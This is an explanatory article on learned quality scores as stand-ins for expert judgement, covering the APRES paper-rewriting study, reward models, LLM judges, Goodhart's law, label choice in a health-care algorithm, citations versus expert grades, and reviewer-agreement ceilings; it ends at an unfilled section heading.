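# Learned scores as stand-ins for expert judgement of quality

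## What a learned quality score is and what it stands in for

A learned quality score is a model's prediction of how good experts would judge something to be, such as a scientific paper, a student's essay, a translation or a chatbot's answer. People build these scores because expert judgement is slow and expensive. The biggest machine-learning conferences now receive tens of thousands of papers a year, and a company that trains a chatbot needs to judge far more answers than it could pay people to read. A model can grade them all cheaply, but its grades are still predictions, and how far people can rely on them depends on how the score was built and how it is used.

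### A complete case: APRES

In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a score for scientific papers and then rewrote papers to raise it. They collected 26,707 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, to predict how many citations each would have twelve months after it became public. They counted "influential citations" from the search engine Semantic Scholar, which are meant to exclude passing mentions.

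The predictions come from a rubric, meaning a list of questions that a reviewer might ask about a paper. Nobody wrote the final rubric by hand. A program searched for it in a loop:

1. A large language model (LLM) proposes a rubric, or alters the best one so far.
2. A second LLM reads every paper and grades it on every item.
3. A regression model learns to predict citations from the grades, and the program measures how far its predictions miss on average.
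4. The program keeps the rubric with the smallest error and returns to the first step.

The regression in step 3 is a negative binomial one. It suits citations because they are whole numbers that never fall below zero and vary a great deal from paper to paper. In its usual form, for a paper $p$ with grades $s_{p,1}, \dots, s_{p,k}$, the model predicts an expected count

$$\mu_p = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{p,1} + \dots + \beta_k s_{p,k}),$$

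and it takes the variance of the actual count to be $\mu_p + \alpha\mu_p^2$. The fit chooses a weight $\beta$ for each rubric item. The term with $\alpha$ allows for more scatter than the simplest model of counts would.

The error dropped quickly in the first 25 rounds and settled after about 100. It ended 19.6% below that of the next best method. The other methods included models that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a paper's content, and another way of searching for rubrics. Scores from the conferences' own reviewers predicted citations less well than the embeddings did. One rubric the search produced has more than 60 items, ranging from technical correctness to whether the paper has a "memorable takeaway".

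The second stage edits papers to maximise their rubric scores. One LLM grades a paper and comments on it, another proposes edits to the text, and the first grades the new version. This repeats for up to 120 rounds, and the program carries the best version forward each time. The instructions forbid changes to the experimental results, and the software blocks edits to tables.

The program maximises the plain average of the rubric grades, not the citation count that the regression predicts. The regression gives each rubric item its own weight, which could be close to zero or even negative, while the average weights every item equally. The 19.6% therefore applies to the regression's prediction rather than to the related average that the rewriting raises.

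With OpenAI's o3 model, the average grade rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers, 2.98 for clear rejects and 1.67 for clear accepts, on items graded from 0 to 10. That alone is weak evidence of improvement, since the program was searching for higher grades. Human judgements provide better evidence. Zhao and colleagues showed 364 pairs of papers, each an original and its revision, to researchers and engineers who had a relevant PhD or were working towards one. Three of them read each pair without knowing which version was which. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs, or 79%. All three readers preferred it in 174 pairs, two in 113, one in 65 and none in 12.

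This is a large effect on presentation. The program could not rerun an experiment or repair a method, so the readers were comparing two accounts of the same research, although Zhao and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that no edit altered the substance. The test did not show that the science improved, and nobody tracked the revised papers to see whether they were cited more. The test also did not show how much of the effect came from the rubric, because the readers never saw a paper that an LLM had revised without it. Zhao and colleagues report that the gain for borderline papers shrank from 3.33 to 1.24 without the rubric, but they measured that gain using the rubric's own grades.

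In their ethics statement, the group describes the rubric as a surrogate objective, meaning a score one maximises because one cannot measure the actual goal directly or in time. They warn against treating it as a definitive measure of quality and write that human experts "remain the ultimate arbiters of scientific merit".

### Target, label and score

APRES involves three things that are easy to confuse. The target is the quality we care about, here scientific merit. The label stands in for the target and is the recorded judgement or outcome that the model learns to predict, here influential citations after a year. The score stands in for the label and is the model's prediction, here a grade from the rubric.

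Error can enter this chain in two places, and the remedies differ. One is between the target and the label. Citations depend partly on things other than merit, such as the number of people working on a topic or, as *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications* (2024) found, the length of the paper and of its reference list. More data and a stronger model don't fix this, because even a model that predicted citations perfectly would reproduce the whole gap between citations and merit.

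The score can also differ from the label. Part of this difference is ordinary prediction error, which more data reduces. But an error rate measured on the original papers may not hold for the revised ones, because people wrote the originals without the rubric in mind, while a program wrote the revisions to score well on it. A program can improve the grammar and structure that some rubric items cover. Rewording can't correct the mathematics or make the comparisons fair, but more confident prose may still raise the grades for those items.

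*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the first gap by defining a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations expected over all future years. Citations are then the target and hardly a stand-in, and the only shortfall is that any actual count has to stop at some point. The paper acknowledges near its end that citations are imperfect feedback. Still, anyone who wants to know whether the resulting model recognises good science must first stop equating impact with citations.

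### Three ways to build a score

The most direct method is regression on ratings. Experts rate a few thousand items or more, and a model learns to output a number close to the rating. Translation research has worked this way for years. CometKiwi, a learned metric from 2022, takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts the rating a person would give the translation. A small model trained on the right labels can be very good at one narrow task and poor at a closely related one. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared CometKiwi with GPT-4o, a far larger general model, on hard pairs of translations where the task was to pick the one that people had rated higher. CometKiwi was right on 86% of the pairs translated from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, but on only 59% of the pairs translated from Chinese into English, against 77% for GPT-4o.

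Ratings have a practical drawback, which is that one person's 7 may be another's 5. A reward model avoids this by learning from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better, and the model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. Developers then use that number to train another model, hence the name. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

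$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison and a lead of two points 88%. Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood: as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they adjust it until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$ over all pairs in which $a$ won.

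The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that preferences are never circular, that a single number captures them, and that it makes no difference who is judging. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. If half the readers want brevity and half want detail, the fitted score will describe neither group. The preference label can also still differ from the target, quality, since a person may prefer a confident answer that is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

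The easiest method to start with is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. In the simplest version, the prompt contains a rubric and the item, and the model returns a grade. Much of the method's appeal is that no one has to collect labels first. However, the rubric may not define the quality being measured. Gehrmann cites two studies in which the amount of detail in the instructions made little difference to how well judges performed, and infers that the models rely on notions of quality already learned in training. If so, the grades still depend on a label of sorts, one that nobody chose and that is spread through the model's training data.

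Gehrmann also compared LLM judges with a trained metric at judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. The metric, trained on human verdicts from the same dataset, correlated with those verdicts at 0.59. The best of six LLM judges, all general models from 2025 or earlier, reached 0.50. Newer models may do as well as the trained metric, and Gehrmann notes that other researchers found LLM judges did better than trained metrics in similar tests.

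In practice, researchers combine these methods. APRES uses an LLM judge to produce the grades and a regression to relate them to a label. Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations. They trained language models to reason about each pair and predict which one was cited more. Their best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the strongest model without this training. Their model also picked the paper that ICLR reviewers had rated higher in 88.5% of 611 pairs, which is some evidence that citations and expert opinion overlap. But it picked the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time, so part of what it learned may be which papers get noticed.

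### Goodhart's law

Gehrmann groups metrics, reward models and LLM judges together as tools that take in a piece of text and return a number meant to match human opinion. But Gehrmann advises against using a metric and a reward model interchangeably, because under Goodhart's law a measure becomes less informative once people use it as a target.

Goodhart's law comes from British monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his years as an adviser at the Bank of England, Goodhart (1997) describes estimating an equation in 1970 that showed a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. After the Bank lifted the controls in 1971, banks competed for deposits by offering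 much better rates. The broad money supply grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of its estimation. The equation for a narrower measure of money, on which the Bank had placed less weight, kept working. Goodhart noticed the same pattern in other countries, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its guide.

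He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney, writing that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which invited him, lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first to mention the law. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about the auditing of British universities. By "target" she means a number that people try to reach, which corresponds to the score in the chain from target to label to score.

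The relationship in Goodhart's example broke down without anyone cheating. It held under one set of rules, and the policy that relied on it changed those rules. APRES has the same problem, because its regression describes papers from a time when no one was writing for the rubric. Goodhart's law is a tendency, though, and the 287 papers whose revisions readers preferred suggest that people can optimize for a score to some extent before it stops tracking quality. That extent has to be measured for each score.

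### From describing to rewarding

The demands on a learned quality score depend on its use, and describing a group of papers demands the least. For example, an editor may want to know whether this year's submissions are better on average than last year's. The score can be badly wrong about single papers as long as the errors cancel out in the average, which they don't if they push a whole year's papers in the same direction.

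A committee that accepts the top quarter of submissions by score needs agreement on items, meaning that the score orders existing papers much as experts would. It isn't enough for errors to cancel out on average, because a paper whose score happens to be too high is more likely to be accepted.

Judging a change is harder still. Using a score to tell whether a second draft improves on the first requires agreement on changes, meaning that when an edit raises the score, the target should tend to go up too. A score can have agreement on items without agreement on changes. For example, if longer papers are somewhat better on average, a score that favours length would order existing papers reasonably well, but padding a paper would raise its score while making it worse.

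In training, a program makes many such changes and keeps those that raise the score. Tong and colleagues used one of their citation judges to train generators of research ideas. Each generator wrote a batch of ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Afterwards, a panel of three other LLMs preferred the larger trained generator's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of the starting papers. No one has carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether they are better research. Training for too long can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after the target has stalled or begun to fall.

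Rewarding people by the score is its most demanding use. Authors whose careers depend on the score will learn what changes it, and unlike a rewriting program, they can change their topic, their timing and whom they cite. Where citations are the label, this alters the label as well as the score, and the next model is then trained on records that the last one helped to distort. Zhao and colleagues name several of these dangers in their ethics statement, including authors writing for citation-like signals, papers coming to read alike, and a disadvantage for research communities unlike those in the training data.

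## Choosing the judgements the score will learn from

A model reproduces whatever its labels record, so anyone who builds a quality score has to choose the label first. The most convenient labels are usually those already on file, such as past ratings, acceptance decisions or citation counts. A case from medicine shows how much can depend on this choice, because researchers could compare the label with something much closer to what the score was meant to measure.

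### When the label is cost and the target is health

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

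The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, without race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The label was therefore cost, although the target was health need. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers had scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could check the score against both cost and health. They tested whether patients with the same score $R$ had the same average outcome $Y$ in both groups:

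$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}].$$

This held quite well for costs. At the median score, Black patients cost \$5,147 the following year and White patients \$4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. It did not hold for health, since at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

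Both results hold because Black patients generated \$1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible reasons for this gap, including barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination. An accurate prediction of cost has to reproduce the gap. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

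They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

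Each model was also reasonably accurate on the outcomes it had not been trained to predict. A developer comparing only their accuracy would have had no strong reason to prefer one, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing only the label, from cost to an index that combined health and cost, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' discretion over enrolment had reduced the bias far less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rate within each score band would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest patients by predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

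The count of chronic conditions is also a label, since a diagnosis enters the records only after a patient sees a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the measured one. The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and the health systems assumed that these were the sickest. Still, blood tests gave the researchers a check that did not depend on cost. There is no comparable test for scientific merit, so people who score papers have to argue about which label comes closest to it.

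### Four kinds of label

Expert ratings can come closest to the target, because raters can directly judge the quality we care about. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), groups of academics tend to define research quality by rigour, originality and significance, and to leave out citations. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national research assessment, uses the same three criteria, and its grades direct about £2 billion of funding a year. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) explains that two experts grade each piece of work separately and then agree on a grade, panels compare their standards, and the work receives one to four stars.

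Grading by experts takes a lot of labour. In the 2021 exercise, just over 1,000 experts graded 185,594 pieces of work, or about 370 each within roughly a year. That leaves little time for close reading. The experts also can't cover every topic. For example, the panel responsible for library and information science had no specialist in citation statistics. Ratings therefore tend to disadvantage people whose topics or methods the raters don't know or don't like. Thelwall and colleagues also mention possible bias by institution and gender.

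Journals and conferences already make accept/reject decisions, so using them to train a score requires no extra reviewing. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the record of which journals published which papers. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, and language models learned to predict a paper's tier from a short pitch that gave its question and theory but no methods or results. The best models were right for 55.0% of pitches in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, the best model was right for 59.2% of pitches, while a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right for 41.6%.

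This result doesn't show that the model judges research better than the editors do, because the test counted the journal's tier as the right answer, and the journals had seen methods and results that the model and the editors were not given. It does show that journals' choices follow learnable patterns of topic and framing. Some of those patterns are unwelcome, and Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. The standard also changes over time, so a model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 rated about 50% too many recent pitches "exceptional". Finally, a decision doesn't distinguish a paper that narrowly missed from a hopeless one.

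Gong and colleagues prefer decisions to citations because citations take years to build up and depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks. But in seven of their eight fields they checked the journal tiers against measures of citation impact, so citations still have some influence on their label. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), on prestige in peer review, argues that the venue where a paper finally appears also depends partly on social factors.

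Later outcomes show what other people did with the work, which no reviewer can know in advance, but they take time to accumulate. *Bias at the Borderline* counts citations over three years, so newer papers have no complete count yet. Someone also has to trace each rejected paper to wherever it later appeared. Online attention usually builds up sooner, but it is a weaker guide to quality. In *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2022), Thelwall, Kousha and others compared REF grades for more than 67,000 articles with counts of tweets, news stories, blog posts and readers on Mendeley, a reference manager. Of these, reader counts matched the grades best in most fields, but citations matched them better still. Labels based on later outcomes disadvantage authors in small fields, authors with few contacts, and anyone whose work is slow to catch on.

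User preferences are the fastest label to collect, since a chatbot's users can react within seconds. They show whether an answer pleased the person who asked, which is sometimes all that matters, as when the question is about tone, but they don't capture anything that person cannot check. Authors' ratings of the reviews they receive have the same problem. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, notes that style and self-interest can sway ratings of AI-written reviews. Training on preferences can also make a model lenient. When Gong and colleagues had 11 general-purpose models grade 120 management pitches, six never used the lowest grade, although a quarter of the pitches belonged there. They blame training on human preferences, which rewards agreeable answers, but they did not test that explanation. Relying on preferences puts people whose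 needs differ from the typical user's at a disadvantage, and it undervalues true answers that people don't want to hear.

### How well citations track research quality

Citations are the most tempting of these labels for research because they are free, numerical and available for millions of papers. The largest test of them against expert judgement is the REF study by Thelwall and colleagues. They first made citation counts comparable across fields and years by computing, for an article with $c$ citations,

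$$\frac{\ln(1+c)}{\text{average of } \ln(1+c) \text{ in the same field and year}}.$$

The logarithm stops a few very highly cited articles from dominating the average, and a value of 1 means the article is cited about as often as is typical worldwide. They then correlated this number with the REF grades of 87,739 journal articles in 34 fields.

The correlation was positive in every field but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, physics, biology and medicine, and lowest in the arts and humanities. As a rough guide, if both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.57 would mean that the more cited of two articles was also the better one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers submitted what they considered their best work, and a narrow range of quality usually lowers a correlation. But 11 of the panels could consult citation data when their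 experts disagreed, which may have raised it.

Even the 25 most-cited articles in a field never all received the top grade, though they came close in seven fields. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to give background, to please an editor or to refute a claim, and the fraudulent article linking the MMR vaccine to autism is highly cited. Citations reflect influence on other scientists better than they reflect the other qualities experts look for, so citation counts can understate the quality of work whose strength is rigour, novelty or usefulness outside academia. *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025) also reviews evidence that papers with more authors, more tables and shorter titles attract more citations.

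In machine learning, the link looks weaker still. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared review scores with citations for 15,002 accepted papers from OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions and their reviews. The correlation was 0.19 overall and about 0.1 for NeurIPS. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) found a correlation of 0.57 for 126 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. That sample left out uncited papers and deliberately included far more very good and very bad papers than a normal year's submissions, which raises a correlation. The sampling may not fully explain the higher figure, because the correlation was still 0.43 among the accepted papers alone. But there were only 74 accepted papers, and an earlier study of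 ICLR 2020 found 0.17 among accepted posters, so 0.1 to 0.2 is the safer assumption for accepted machine-learning papers.

The choice of label also affects which scoring method appears best. Huang and Zhou ranked five ways of having an LLM grade papers by how well they matched reviewers' scores, citations and acceptance decisions, and each label gave a different order. The method that graded papers in groups of five came first on citations, with a correlation of 0.38, but its correlation with reviewers' scores was only 0.24, compared with 0.35 for a method based on head-to-head comparisons. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that, across 2,995 articles, GPT-5's grades matched citations better than experts' ratings did, which could count for or against GPT-5 depending on which label one trusts.

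The strongest case for citations as a label comes from Tong and colleagues, who trained citation judges on pairs of papers matched by field and date. To check whether the judges were merely recognising famous authors or popular topics, they tested them on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same researcher and came from the same specialism and quarter, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. The best judge was also right on 83.1% of pairs published after its training data ended.

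However, the judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could not check a proof or notice an unfair comparison. Anything they learned about merit had to come from the choice of problem and the way the authors present it. In one example, the judge correctly prefers a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, reasoning that optimisation methods stay relevant for longer. This is a sensible forecast of what other researchers will use, and good scientists need to make such forecasts too, but it is not evidence that the algorithm works as its authors claim.

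### Stating what a score is evidence of

Hullman separates two jobs that developers of AI reviewing tools often treat as one. The first is checking integrity, which means testing whether a paper is what its authors say it is, for example whether their code reproduces the reported numbers or whether the cited works exist. Failing such a check is a serious problem, but passing it is little evidence of the paper's worth. The second job, which Hullman calls epistemic filtering, is using signals to decide which research is more valuable. In a survey of 23 recent papers, Hullman found authors moving from the first job to the second, often by showing that software can detect a signal and assuming that the signal indicates quality.

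Training a score to predict replication is risky because replication is an imperfect test of whether a finding is true. A real effect can fail to replicate because the new experiment was too small, and a false one can replicate every time if all the experiments share the same flaw, such as test questions that leaked into a model's training data. A score trained on citations should not be used to check research integrity, since fabricated results can attract citations.

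Hullman therefore asks developers to write down what each signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it serves, what must be true for it to help, and how it can fail. The template also covers how people may misread the signal and how authors may adapt to it. For a score trained on citations, it could look like this:

| Component | Entry for a citation-trained score |
|---|---|
| State it informs about | How much other researchers in the field will use the paper over the next three years |
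| Signal | A prediction from the title and abstract, learned from pairs of papers matched by field and date |
| Decision it serves | The order in which editors read new submissions; they reject nothing because of the score |
| Linking assumption | Researchers in this field mostly cite work because they use it, and what predicted citations in the past still does |
| Failure cases | Sound work in a small specialism; ideas that catch on late; papers that people cite in order to refute; errors that an abstract doesn't reveal |
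| Risk of misreading | Editors take a high score as a sign that the findings are correct |
| Risk of adaptation | Authors move to popular topics and write abstracts that promise more |

The first row matters most. "Scientific quality" would be too vague an entry, because a signal can be informative about one part of quality and useless for another. Hullman makes this precise with decision theory. Let $\theta$ be the unknown state, $s$ the signal, $a$ an action such as accepting or rejecting, and $u(a,\theta)$ how good that action is in that state. The value of the signal is then

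$$V = E_s\Big[\max_a E[u(a,\theta) \mid s]\Big] - \max_a E[u(a,\theta)],$$

the expected result of deciding with the signal minus the expected result of deciding without it. If no possible value of the signal would change the decision, $V$ is zero. Using a model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman calculated the value of knowing whether a result was statistically significant or had replicated. Both helped in judging how strong an effect was relative to the noise. Neither helped in judging whether the reported direction of the effect was right.

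Writing down a linking assumption lets other people test it. Filling in a table doesn't validate anything, as Hullman accepts, and a developer can always write a flattering assumption. The assumption in the table above can be checked against the REF correlations, which make it fairly plausible in chemistry and hard to defend in the arts.

### One number, several values

Hullman's caution rests on an older argument from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by several values, including accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that these can conflict. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one, but it became more accurate only after years of further work. Until then, a reviewer who put accuracy first would have had good reason to reject it. The philosopher Helen Longino stresses that such standards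 also depend on the community that applies them.

Any single score settles these conflicts by giving each value a weight. Suppose one paper earns 9 for accuracy and 3 for novelty, and another earns 5 and 8. With equal weights the second paper wins by 6.5 to 6, but if accuracy counts double, the first wins by 7 to 6. In a learned score the weights come from the label, and often nobody has examined them. A model trained on citations favours whatever attracted citations, and one trained on reviewers' ratings inherits the reviewers' priorities, which may leave out something important. For example, Huang and Zhou cite an analysis of 8,586 accepted ICLR papers in which the average review score had no correlation with a measure of how far a paper disrupted its field.

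The natural reply is that institutions have to weight these values anyway. A journal with room for a quarter of its submissions must rank a careful but modest paper against a bold but shaky one. The REF combines originality, significance and rigour into one grade and uses it to allocate money. Institutions that refuse to use a number still weight these values, but it is harder to see how.

This reply is right about the need to choose, but it doesn't justify using one learned score to choose everywhere. The REF's panels interpret quality differently by subject. Health research panels may credit the scale and difficulty of a study, while arts panels look for work that others must refer to. Journals differ too, so a paper that one editor finds too speculative can go to another who likes speculation. If every journal used the same score, such a paper would get the same answer everywhere.

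One remedy is to train a separate score for each criterion and let the institution set the weights openly when it makes a decision. This works only if the experts who supply the labels judge the criteria separately. In the reviews that Hoepner and colleagues collected, ratings on every aspect of a paper rose with the overall score, especially those for impact and clarity. Good papers may be good in several ways at once, or reviewers may form one general impression and rate each aspect to match it.

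## Checking the score against expert judgement

The builders of a score can test it by comparing its grades with those of experts on items not used in its training. How closely the score should match the experts depends on how closely the experts agree with each other, and in research they disagree a good deal.

### How far experts agree with each other

Some of the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, which has twice had two committees judge the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the 2014 experiment, which they ran as that year's programme chairs. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers into two groups and had each group review those papers independently. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

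| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each had accepted 23.5% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 36%, and each would have rejected 76.5% of the papers that the other accepted. The committees did better than chance, but by less than many researchers had expected.

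NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of them and that a different committee would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers. The conference had grown about fivefold since the first experiment, so growth doesn't seem to have made its decisions more arbitrary. The 23% figure may be slightly too high, because some authors put more effort into defending whichever copy of their paper had the better reviews. In 50 pairs, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher average rating.

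Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a rating reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. They split the rating $y_{ij}$ that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's particular opinion of this paper. Across about 6,000 ratings, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, the shared part makes up $1.28/(1.28+1.27)$, or half, of the variance. This share is the reliability of a rating, which would be 1 if reviewers always agreed and 0 if their ratings had nothing in common.

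### The ceiling on agreement

No score can predict the part of a rating that is peculiar to one reviewer. Write the rating as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the shared opinion and $E$ is the reviewer's own deviation from it, and assume that $E$ is unrelated to both $T$ and the score $S$. Then only $T$ contributes to the correlation between score and rating:

$$\text{corr}(S,X) = \frac{\text{cov}(S,T)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_X} = \text{corr}(S,T)\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \text{corr}(S,T)\,\sqrt{\rho},$$

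where $\rho = \sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$ is the reliability. A perfect score has a correlation of 1 with $T$, so its correlation with a single rating is at most $\sqrt{\rho}$. At a reliability of 0.4 the ceiling is 0.63. A developer who measures a correlation of 0.5 in that situation might think the score mediocre, but it implies a correlation of 0.79 with the shared opinion.

Averaging several ratings raises the ceiling because the individual deviations partly cancel out. The average of $k$ ratings has the reliability

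$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With four raters and $\rho = 0.4$, this comes to 0.73, and the ceiling rises to 0.85.

The correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper is an estimate of $\rho$, and recent estimates are low. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.18 across all of ICLR 2026, using ratings from before the authors replied. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found 0.26 for papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language technology conferences.

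| Ratings | Reliability of one rating | Ceiling against one rating | Ceiling against the average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, before replies | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| ACL Rolling Review, 2024–2025 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Example above | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| NeurIPS 2014, corrected for generosity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The NeurIPS reliability estimate of 0.5 may be too high. At that reliability, the average ratings of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at 0.75, but in the experiment they correlated at 0.55, which points to a reliability of about 0.29. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would appear in the model as agreement about the paper.

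Two reviewers' ratings correlate at $\rho$, and these formulas show that a perfect score would correlate with one reviewer's rating at $\sqrt{\rho}$. A score that "matches human agreement" by correlating with a reviewer's rating at only $\rho$ is about as good a guide to the reviewers' shared opinion as one more reviewer would be. That may be useful, but the correlation is well below the $\sqrt{\rho}$ that a perfect score would reach.

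The ceiling fails if the score and the reviewer make the same mistakes, as they might when the reviewer has asked a similar LLM for help. $T$ is what reviewers share, and that can be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose that experts have rated five papers and accepted two, and that a score predicts each paper's chance of acceptance:

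| Paper | Average expert rating | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Accept | 0.6 |
| B | 7 | Accept | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | Reject | 0.7 |
| D | 4 | Reject | 0.3 |
| E | 2 | Reject | 0.1 |

Rank correlation compares the two orderings. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ items without ties, Spearman's version is $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Paper A is first for the experts and third by score, and B and C each move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the correlation is 0.7.

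Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the score ranks in the same order as the experts. Here the score ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly and gets A–B and A–C wrong, so its accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. There are six such pairs, and only A–C is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.83. Unlike pairwise accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the order of A and B, because the experts accepted both.

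A score is calibrated if about 70% of the papers it gives a 70% chance of acceptance are accepted, and likewise for other percentages. Checking this takes hundreds of papers. Halving every score in the table would ruin the calibration but leave the first three measures unchanged. A score that gave every paper the overall acceptance rate would be calibrated but couldn't rank anything. An editor who only wants to decide what to read first needs good ranking, while one who acts on a cutoff such as "below 10%" also needs calibration.

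The average size of the error is a popular alternative, but it can mislead when ratings cluster. Hatzel and colleagues found that always predicting 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 missed the average human rating by 0.68 points. GPT-5.4 with its best prompt missed by 0.69, although, unlike the constant prediction, it could rank the papers to some extent.

### How well current scores agree with experts

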